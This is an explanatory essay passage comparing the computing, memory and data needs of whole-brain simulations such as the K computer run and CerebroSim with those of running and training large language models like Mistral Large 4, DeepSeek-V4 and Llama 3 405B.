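In a much-quoted run on Japan's K computer, a team led by Markus Diesmann used 82,944 processors to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team's own paper, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), reports a slightly larger record network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test their software and the machine, not to learn about the brain.

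The press release describes this simulation as 1% of the brain's network. That is right for synapses if the brain has 10^15 of them, but the simulation included about 2% of the brain's neurons. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, put the same simulation at about 10% of the human cortex, based on a cortex with 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses.

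Diesmann predicted in 2013 that exaflop machines would be able to simulate every neuron and synapse in the brain. His group now plans to run such a simulation on JUPITER, an exaflop machine. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the team has already demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER. Those figures appear in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), but the test it reports was smaller and ran on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. It used up to 1,024 GPUs (graphics processors, which also run most AI models). Each GPU held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses, for a total of about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

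To study larger machines, the researchers had four processes each build their share of a much bigger network, the rest of which was never built. This shows how much memory and set-up time the full network would need, but it doesn't simulate any activity, so the figure of 20 billion neurons on JUPITER is a projection.

Other teams have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* adds that it has 86 connected regions. It models the biophysics of each cell, whereas CerebroSim uses integrate-and-fire neurons. CerebroSim has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, yet the mouse simulation still occupied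 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues built a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and fitted its activity to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) call this an important milestone, but say that such experiments can only paint the brain "in broad strokes".

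| Year | Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich's brain-sized model | 27 processors | 10^11 | Almost 10^15 | 50 days |
| 2013 | Random test network | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| 2018 | Macaque visual cortex | JUQUEEN, 1,024 nodes | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 12 minutes |
| 2024 | Lu and colleagues' brain model | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | – |
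| 2025 | Macaque visual cortex | 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | – |
| 2026 | CerebroSim | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated |

CerebroSim's main computation took just under 50 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity it simulated, so its slowdown is unknown. The two macaque runs show how much faster a simulation can become when the network stays the same size. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* reports that simulating one second of activity took 12 minutes. Seven years later, Golosio and colleagues simulated one second of the same model in about 15 seconds.

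Learning and many brain diseases unfold over weeks or months, so Wang and Aimone want simulations that run much faster than real time. At the K computer's speed, simulating one day of brain activity would take six and a half years.

### Why arithmetic is rarely the limit

Arithmetic accounts for little of the K computer's 40 minutes. In Kunkel and colleagues' version of the network, each neuron fired 4.5 times a second on average. With 10.4 trillion synapses, that is about 4.7 × 10^13 spikes through synapses for each simulated second. At Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike, processing them takes 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP. Updating every neuron each tenth of a millisecond, at 13 FLOP per update, adds only another 2 × 10^14 FLOP. At its peak speed of 11.3 petaflop/s, the machine could have done all this arithmetic in under half a second, but the simulation took 2,400 seconds.

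Brain simulations on newer machines also run far below the hardware's maximum speed. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or 1.1% of the 2.2 exaflop/s combined peak of the nodes it used. This is close to LineShine's 22 petaflop/s on the memory-bound HPCG benchmark. The mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, under 2% of Fugaku's speed on dense arithmetic.

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a model with 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, which produced some of the rhythms seen in real brains. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes a statement from his website that simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days on 27 processors running at 3 GHz. Together, those processors go through 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in 50 days. Even at four operations per cycle each, the total would be only 1.4 × 10^18 operations. An exaflop/s machine could do that in about 1.4 seconds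 if it could keep its arithmetic units busy.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does. Wang and Aimone also think the largest machines have roughly enough FLOP/s to model every synapse in a simple way. But they expect the requirement to rise steeply once models include learning, random synapses and realistic dendrites, possibly far beyond what conventional supercomputers can do.

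### Room for the synapses

The memory a simulation needs depends mostly on the number of synapses and the bytes stored for each. A synapse's strength can fit in one byte, but identifying the receiving neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Jordan and colleagues allow two 64-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, per synapse. The K computer's software used 24 bytes for each synapse that could learn. The table gives the totals in petabytes (10^15 bytes).

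| Bytes per synapse | What they cover | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strength only | 0.1 | 1 |
| 16 | Two 64-bit numbers | 1.6 | 16 |
| 24 | A learning synapse on the K computer | 2.4 | 24 |
| About 100 | All the memory used on the K computer, per synapse | 10 | 100 |

LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is ample for 10^14 synapses, which need 1.6 petabytes, but too little for 10^15, which need 16 petabytes. Only about 1.5 petabytes is fast memory attached directly to the processors, which is slightly too little for even 10^14 synapses.

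The last row is so much higher because a program also has to store where to send each spike. At 24 bytes each, the K computer's 10.4 trillion synapses would have filled 0.25 petabytes, but the simulation used about 1 petabyte. When a neuron's several thousand targets are scattered at random over 80,000 nodes, most nodes hold none of them and a few hold just one. The software still has to record on every node which neurons have a target there, and each short list of targets takes up extra space.

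Like Izhikevich's program, CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating its wiring instead of storing it. A computer generates "random" numbers from a formula, so the same starting value always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, the program can therefore use a starting value based on the neuron's identity to recompute the targets, strengths and delays of its connections, then discard them. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The whole-brain model still needs at least 4,608 nodes, with 2.7 petabytes of memory in total.

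This method uses plentiful arithmetic to save scarce memory, but it only works if the synapses never change. If learning changes a synapse's strength, the formula can't reproduce the new value, so the program has to store it. A brain-sized model in which synapses throughout the network changed would need the storage listed in the table.

### Moving the data

Even when the data for all the synapses fits in memory, the processors have to read it. If each neuron fires once a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each handle one spike a second, and reading 16 bytes for each synapse requires 1.6 to 16 petabytes a second. LineShine's fast memory can deliver about 180 petabytes a second, but only when a program reads long stretches of neighbouring data. Simulating spikes requires reading blocks of a few thousand synapses from different parts of memory and updating neurons that are also scattered through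 it.

A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, as some exaflop estimates assume, would need far more memory bandwidth: 1,600 to 16,000 petabytes a second, or 9 to 88 times what the fast memory can supply. At one FLOP per update, the arithmetic would require 0.1 to 1 exaflop/s, which is within LineShine's peak. So a machine can have enough FLOP/s for this method and still run it dozens of times too slowly.

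Spikes also have to travel between nodes. The K computer's software sent every spike to every node, and each node picked out the ones it needed. With this method, if 86 billion neurons fired once a second and each spike took 8 bytes, every node would receive about 690 gigabytes a second, but a LineShine node can take in only about 200. Most of that traffic would be useless, because Jordan and colleagues calculate that with many more than 10,000 nodes, a neuron with 10,000 random targets probably has none on any particular node.

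Sending each spike only to the nodes that need it is better, but it creates a huge number of tiny messages. With 10^14 synapses, each neuron has about 1,200 targets, and if the wiring is random, nearly all of them are on different nodes. The machine would then have to send about 10^14 messages a second, or 0.8 petabytes of data. LineShine's network can carry 4.5 petabytes a second in theory, but its links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, and CerebroSim's average message is 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. At that rate the whole machine could carry 0.2 petabytes a second, a quarter of what is needed.

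Real brains are easier to simulate than random networks in this respect, because about half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from nearby cells, which a program can keep on the same node. CerebroSim also bundles messages going the same way. Spikes in this model take an average of 76 time steps to travel along an axon, so the program sends them early, while the processors are still calculating. Together these methods made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with the standard way of exchanging messages.

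### How the requirements grow with the animal

The memory needed to simulate a brain rises quickly from worm to human. The figures in the next table are based on 16 bytes per synapse and exclude bookkeeping data. The figure for the worm *C. elegans* is an upper limit, calculated as if each of its 302 neurons connected to all the others.

| Nervous system | Synapses | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
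| *C. elegans* | At most 90,902 connected pairs | 1.5 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 54.5 million | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Mouse cortex, as modelled on Fugaku | 26 billion | 0.4 terabytes |
| Human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,600 to 16,000 terabytes |

A phone could store the fly's synapses, and a single LineShine node could store the mouse cortex's, if each synapse is modelled simply. A detailed model like the one on Fugaku needs more memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one GPU can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. Researchers still don't have faithful copies of small animals' brains, which suggests that hardware is not the main obstacle.

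### The missing data

Feng and colleagues built their simulation from MRI scans, which divide the brain into small blocks, because they had no map of a human brain's synapses. One kind of scan shows how much grey matter each block contains, and they assigned neurons in proportion. Another tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres, and they used it to estimate how likely each block is to connect to each other block. The program then filled in the individual connections at random, drawing their strengths and delays from bell curves.

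An average block holds about 870,000 neurons in the modelled cortex and about 46 million elsewhere, so the scans don't show which neuron connects to which. Even so, firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic version of the network than in the normal one. The researchers acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between what such networks produce and what brain scanners record.

To get a real wiring map, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They have done this for several adult fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are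 larger and harder to trace. The images of even a small mammal's brain can fill an exabyte, about 77 times LineShine's memory.

A complete map would still leave out much of what a model needs. Electron microscope images reveal little about which transmitters a neuron releases or which receptors and channels it has, and these help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. Recordings from a living brain could fill some of the gaps, but no method yet captures single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by imaging calcium, a slower and less direct signal.

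Ideally, the recordings and the map would come from the same animal, since no two brains are wired identically. Such paired datasets are very rare. Even when both come from one animal, different combinations of synaptic strengths can often explain the same activity, so experimenters also need to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the rest respond.

Learning is another problem, because a wiring map records the brain's connections at one moment and they keep changing. The K computer's network had a learning rule based on the timing of spikes, but its connections were random. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they judged the biological evidence too weak to set the rules for a whole brain. A copy with the right synapses but the wrong learning rules might behave correctly at first and then diverge from the original, or fail to form new memories.

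### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, is the best test of whether hardware is the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Its neural connections fit in a couple of megabytes, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades. Yet when Carlsmith surveyed the field in 2020, he found that nobody had simulated the worm faithfully.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring diagram, placed in simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. This is more than a brain-sized network of random connections has achieved, but it is far from a copy that does everything the worm does by the same mechanisms. Researchers can tune a model until it crawls correctly without matching how the worm's neurons produce the movement, and the model may then fail in situations they didn't tune it for.

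Researchers can now fill in more of what the diagram lacks. With optogenetics, they can make chosen neurons respond to light, use light to switch them on or off, and record the effect on other neurons. Some have proposed doing this for the worm's whole nervous system to work out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies before anyone spends heavily on mammals. Biologists could then add or remove details from a model to see which ones it needs to predict behaviour and the response to new interventions. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard for judging such a model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

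## How much computing does a running AI model use?

Everyday AI models don't copy a brain's neurons, and running one takes far less arithmetic than simulating a brain. A large open model answering one person performs about 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of the brain's computing rate, if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and a hundred-thousandth of an exaflop/s. Companies still need large data centres to run these models, mainly because the models need a lot of memory and many people use them at once.

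### Two FLOP per parameter

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying these lists by grids of parameters, which are numbers that were set during training. Inference is the term for running a trained model in this way.

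Suppose a layer turns a list of three numbers into a list of two. Its grid has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To get each output, the program multiplies the three inputs by their parameters and adds the products to a running total that starts at zero. The two outputs together take six multiplications and six additions, or 12 FLOP for six parameters. A bigger grid has the same ratio, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

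FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters used

*Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) gives the same reason for the factor of two. The formulas in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) produce results half as large because they count one operation per parameter. The rule also leaves out some small items. For example, *UNREAL* (2026) excludes the parameters that turn each token into its first list of numbers, because the program looks these up without doing arithmetic on them.

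A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models now have a "mixture of experts" design, in which most of the parameters are in separate sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of those sub-networks. Only the parameters used for a token, called its active parameters, count towards the FLOP.

### Mistral Large 4 and other open models

The French company Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). It therefore needs 2 × 49 billion, or about 10^11, FLOP per token, which is about 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second.

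The documentation for the final version lists about 52 billion active parameters, three billion more than the earlier figure, which raises the result by only 6%. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always on.

A speed of 100 tokens a second is realistic for a model of this size. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 69 to 138 tokens a second for the previous version, Mistral Large 3, depending on which company ran it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model with the same number of active parameters as the Mistral preview, produces 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

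The next table applies the rule to these models and two others. The parameter counts for DeepSeek's models come from the company's own reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Llama 3 405B, an older model from Meta, is dense.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Tokens a second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 100 (assumed) | 9.8 × 10^12 |
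| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 78 | 7.7 × 10^12 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 8.2 × 10^10 | 69 to 138 | 5.7 × 10^12 to 1.1 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 3.2 × 10^10 | 100 (assumed) | 3.2 × 10^12 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 | 100 (assumed) | 8.1 × 10^13 |

Llama 3 405B has the fewest parameters in the table but needs the most arithmetic per token, about eight times as much as Mistral Large 4.

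Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the leading closed models, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3* charts model size for open models only. To match the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, a closed model would need to use 10^13 FLOP per token. That would take five trillion active parameters, about 100 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has.

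### When attention matters

The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to earlier ones. The model scores each earlier token's relevance, then adds up information from all of them, weighted by score. Attention therefore takes more computing per token as the text gets longer, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

In a standard model, each earlier token adds 4 × layers × width FLOP to the computation for a new token, where the width is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Half of this is used to calculate the score and half to add up the information. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) therefore splits the computation for a token into a fixed part, 2 FLOP per parameter, and a part that grows with the context, which is all the text the model takes into account.

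Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so each earlier token adds about 8.3 million FLOP to the computation for a new token. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 1% to the 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP for the parameters. Attention and the parameters take equal amounts of arithmetic at about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. At a million tokens, attention takes ten times as much as the parameters.

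Newer models have cut this growth sharply, for example by having each token attend to only a selection of the earlier ones. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation per token at a million tokens than at 4,000. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Two FLOP per active parameter is a good approximation for a model like V4.1-Flash at any context length, but it can be too low by a factor of ten for an older design with a long context.

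### Why one user needs several chips

An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which in theory is fast enough for 100 people using Mistral Large 4 at once, but it can't serve even one because the model doesn't fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. Each token uses only 5% of the model's 1.05 trillion parameters, but all of them have to be in memory because any token might need any of the experts. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that even when compressed to about four bits per parameter, the model fills some 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips.

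Serving one user would leave more than 99% of those four chips' arithmetic capacity idle. To generate a token, they have to read every active parameter from memory, about 28 gigabytes in the compressed version. Nvidia rates the B200's memory at about 8 terabytes a second, so four chips could read the active parameters at most 1,100 times a second. At that speed they would be doing 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while their combined peak at 8 bits is about 1.8 × 10^16.

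The model can't avoid this by working on several of one user's output tokens together, because each depends on the one before. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a model can read a whole prompt in one pass through its layers but needs a separate pass for each token it generates. (Some systems get partly round this by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large one check them all at once.)

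### Serving many users together

The usual remedy is batching. Each time the chips read a parameter from memory, they apply it to tokens from many users' conversations. The amount of useful arithmetic therefore grows with the number of users, while the amount of reading hardly changes.

Keeping a B200's arithmetic units fully busy takes a very large batch. The chip can do about 560 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, but a token needs only about 3.4 FLOP for each byte of compressed parameters, so about 160 tokens would have to share each parameter the chip reads. In Mistral Large 4, each token goes to four of 128 experts, so each expert handles about one token in 32. The batch would therefore need about 5,000 tokens, each from a different user.

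Each user also takes up memory. The program stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, while DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. For 5,000 users with 100,000 tokens of context each, the caches would fill 445 gigabytes with the newer model and 194 terabytes with the first. DeepSeek names computation, storage and data movement as the main obstacles to making its models cheaper to run.

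*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured how much batching helps on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which date from 2021. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 13 billion active parameters, so it needs 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Utilisation is the share of the accelerators' peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. It equals the FLOP per token times the measured speed in tokens per second, divided by AMD's rated peak for the four accelerators, about 1.45 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

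| Work | Tokens a second, all users | FLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating for 1 user | 89 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 0.16% |
| Generating for 32 users | 1,042 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1.9% |
| Generating for 64 users | 1,327 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.4% |
| Reading inputs of about 8,000 tokens | 7,036 to 10,431 | 1.8 × 10^14 to 2.7 × 10^14 | 13% to 19% |

With 64 users, the server produced 15 times as many tokens a second as with one, but each user received 21 tokens a second instead of 89. A company that runs a model has to choose between using its chips fully and answering quickly.

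Reading a prompt makes much better use of the chips than writing a reply does because, once loaded, each parameter can be applied to all of the prompt's tokens. In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), Llama 3 405B read a million tokens in 77 seconds on 128 H100s. Each chip sustained 5.02 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about half its rated 16-bit speed. That is as good as the best large training runs, but most of the arithmetic was for attention because the text was unusually long.

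The AMD results probably understate the utilisation a large company achieves when it generates text, because the chips are old and 64 users is a small batch. But newer chips need even larger batches to reach the same utilisation if their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory speed.

### How many conversations could a data centre run?

Colossus 2, the largest AI site, has a peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits. A model like Mistral Large 4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to produce one stream of text at 100 tokens a second, so the site's peak would support about 290 million streams at once. The table shows how this number falls at lower utilisation, and how much of the site's 1,246 megawatts of electrical power for computing each stream would use if the chips drew full power throughout.

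| Utilisation | Streams | Power per stream |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the theoretical limit | 290 million | 4 watts |
| 10% | 29 million | 43 watts |
| 2.4%, as on the AMD server with 64 users | 7 million | 180 watts |
| 0.06%, one user for every four B200 chips | 160,000 | 7,700 watts |

A few million to a few tens of millions of streams seems reasonable, and memory limits support this range. If the site consisted entirely of B200s, it would have about 650,000 of them, enough for 160,000 copies of the model on four chips each. Seven million streams would then mean 43 users per copy, well within what a batch can hold, whereas the theoretical limit would require 1,800 per copy.

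According to the last column, a stream would use less than the brain's 20 watts only if utilisation were above about 21%. This compares one conversation with everything a brain does, so it doesn't show which gets more done per watt.

A stream is not equivalent to a person either. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to predict how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist in coming decades. He points out that one model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, which makes it hard to say how many individuals there are. Counting operations avoids that problem, but he warns that the results depend heavily on utilisation. In the table, utilisation alone changes the answer by a factor of 1,800.

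### Whole tasks

Comparing rates leaves out how long the work takes. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour working day (28,800 seconds), much of it for seeing, moving and other things unrelated to the job. A model that needs 10^11 FLOP per token can generate a million tokens, several long books' worth of text, with 10^17 FLOP, or about 1/290 of the brain's total.

The gap closes if the model generates much more text than its final answer contains. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can produce up to 384,000 tokens in one response. Developers may also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt, or have several copies work in parallel as agents, which carry out a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If 30 agents each made ten attempts at a million tokens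 per attempt, they would do about as much computing as the brain does in a day.

Reading can add even more. After each step, an agent has to account for everything that has happened so far. Suppose its history grows steadily to a million tokens over 1,000 steps. With a perfect cache, the model processes each token once, which takes 10^17 FLOP. Without a cache, it has to reread an average of 500,000 tokens at every step, which takes 5 × 10^19 FLOP in total.

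| Job | FLOP | Share of a brain's eight hours at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a million tokens | 10^17 | 0.3% |
| Ten attempts at the same job | 10^18 | 3% |
| Ten attempts by each of 30 agents | 3 × 10^19 | About 100% |
| 1,000-step agent with a perfect cache | 10^17 | 0.3% |
| 1,000-step agent with no cache | 5 × 10^19 | 170% |
| Llama 3 405B reading a million tokens once | 4.9 × 10^18 | 17% |

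Only the last row includes attention, which accounts for more than four-fifths of that row's total. Six such readings would use as much arithmetic as the brain does in a day. Real systems cache some of what they read, but not all of it. Mistral charges 70 cents per million input tokens, or 7 cents if they are already in the cache. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to use half as many active parameters for reading as for generating, because agents read so much.

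Published test results give some idea of how much computing a real task takes. Artificial Analysis runs models through nine benchmarks, which include programming, office work and science problems. At its highest reasoning setting, Mistral Large 4 averaged 20 minutes and $2.06 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. At 100 tokens a second, 20 minutes is 120,000 tokens, or 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Mistral charges about 25 cents for that many output tokens, so most of the cost must have been for input. If the remaining $1.81 all went on new input, the model read 2.6 million tokens, and the total rises to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. If it all went on cached input, the total stays close to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

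In the same 20 minutes, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, between 4 and 100 times as much. A person might well need longer for such a task, which would widen the gap. However, the number of tokens a task takes can change with training. The preview of Mistral Large 4 took 39.6 minutes and cost $4.21 per task, and it scored slightly lower than the final version, so a few weeks of further training roughly halved the computation without making the model smaller.

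The number of tokens a model must generate to match the brain's computing over eight hours also depends on the estimate used for the brain. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain performs 3 × 10^17 FLOP in eight hours, which the model matches with three million tokens. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the model would need about 290 billion tokens.

### Parameters and synapses

Mistral Large 4 has about 10^12 parameters, and a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A parameter is somewhat like a synapse, since it sets how strongly one number in the network affects another, much as a synaptic weight sets the size of a spike's effect. But a parameter and a synapse do different amounts of computing, so these counts alone don't show that the model is 100 to 1,000 times too small to match the brain.

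When the model generates 100 tokens a second for one user, it uses each parameter about five times a second on average, because only 5% of the parameters are active for any one token. That makes about 5 × 10^12 parameter uses a second in total. Carlsmith's figures for the brain imply 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second, which is only 2 to 200 times as many. A server running the same model at that speed for each of 64 users would use its parameters about 3 × 10^14 times a second, which is well within the brain's range.

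A model can also apply the same parameters in many places. When it reads a million-token document, the first word and the last pass through the same layers. A brain can't reuse its synapses in this way. The retina detects edges across the whole field of view, and each patch needs its own cells and connections, even where they do much the same job. An image-recognition network can instead store one small edge detector and apply it across the whole picture. Some of the brain's synapses may therefore be, in effect, copies of a much smaller number of settings.

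In other ways a synapse does more than a parameter. Its strength changes with use, over periods from milliseconds to years, while a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. What the user has said is stored in a cache, which doesn't count towards the model's parameters. As far as anyone knows, a brain has no such separate store and must hold both its long-term knowledge and its recent history in its cells and their connections.

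Parameters also serve different purposes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion main parameters and another 196 billion in a memory module, which it consults only sparsely. In DeepSeek's own tests, the basic version of this model matched that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming with a third of the parameters. If models of such different sizes can perform about equally well, a parameter count is a poor measure of how close either is to a brain.

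The number of parameters per synapse varies widely among networks that imitate a single pyramidal neuron. Beniaguev's network used about 7,800 parameters for each of the cell's synapses, and the smallest version by Spieler and colleagues used about six. A network that only had to perform the cell's function, without matching every spike, might need far fewer, perhaps less than one per synapse, but nobody knows what that function is.

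## How does training a model compare with a lifetime of brain activity?

Running a large model takes less arithmetic per second than many estimates give for a brain, but training one takes far more in total. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. That is about 500 times as much, equivalent to almost 16,000 years of brain activity.

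### Thirty years of arithmetic

Thirty years is 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10^9. Over that time, a brain running at Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would perform about 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

To train a language model, developers have it predict the next token in existing text, over and over. After each batch of predictions, the program works out how to adjust every parameter so that the predictions would have been slightly better. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions, so the total is about 6 FLOP for each active parameter and each token, instead of 2. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

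6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's and xAI's models because the companies haven't published the figures needed to calculate it. It estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The table divides each model's total by the amount of computation a brain performs in 30 years.

| Estimate for one brain, FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Llama 3 405B, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
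|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 3,800 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 38 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.5 |

If the brain performs an exaflop/s, even Grok 4's training falls short of one lifetime.

The leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute, but the size of the data centres indicates how large a training run could be. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 would perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. A company using the whole site at that rate for 100 days could train a single model with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

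Developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If a model does work for millions of people, five hundred lifetimes of arithmetic in training comes to less than a thousandth of a lifetime for each of them.

### Words, tokens and everything else

The gap in the amount of text is much wider. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, has a limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens are about 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many. Even someone who read three to four words a second, day and night, for 30 years would read less than four billion words, and Llama 3's training text would still be 3,000 times as long.

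But a child also sees, hears and touches things. In the comments on Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), readers argued about how to count this. One put a person's sensory input at about a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits in 30 years. Another guessed that a token carries at most 20 bits. At 20 bits a token, Llama 3's training text holds about 3 × 10^14 bits, so by this count the person has received about three times as much data as the model.

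Neither count is satisfactory. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and a sentence can sum up hours of observation. The reader who proposed the 10^15 bits thought sight and touch give people a grasp of the physical world that makes language easier to learn. But he also cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a well-known author, as evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. People also choose what to study next, and teachers put the material in a sensible order, while a model trains mostly on unsorted internet text.

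The brain may have to learn from little data because an animal can't easily get more. Developers can double a model's training text by collecting more of it, but an animal would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Another reader suggested that evolution compensated with a larger network. If so, a model much smaller than a brain might match it, given enough text. The objection was that a large network learns faster from new experience, and that learning quickly from a few examples is much of what people mean by intelligence.

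### Evolution's share of the training

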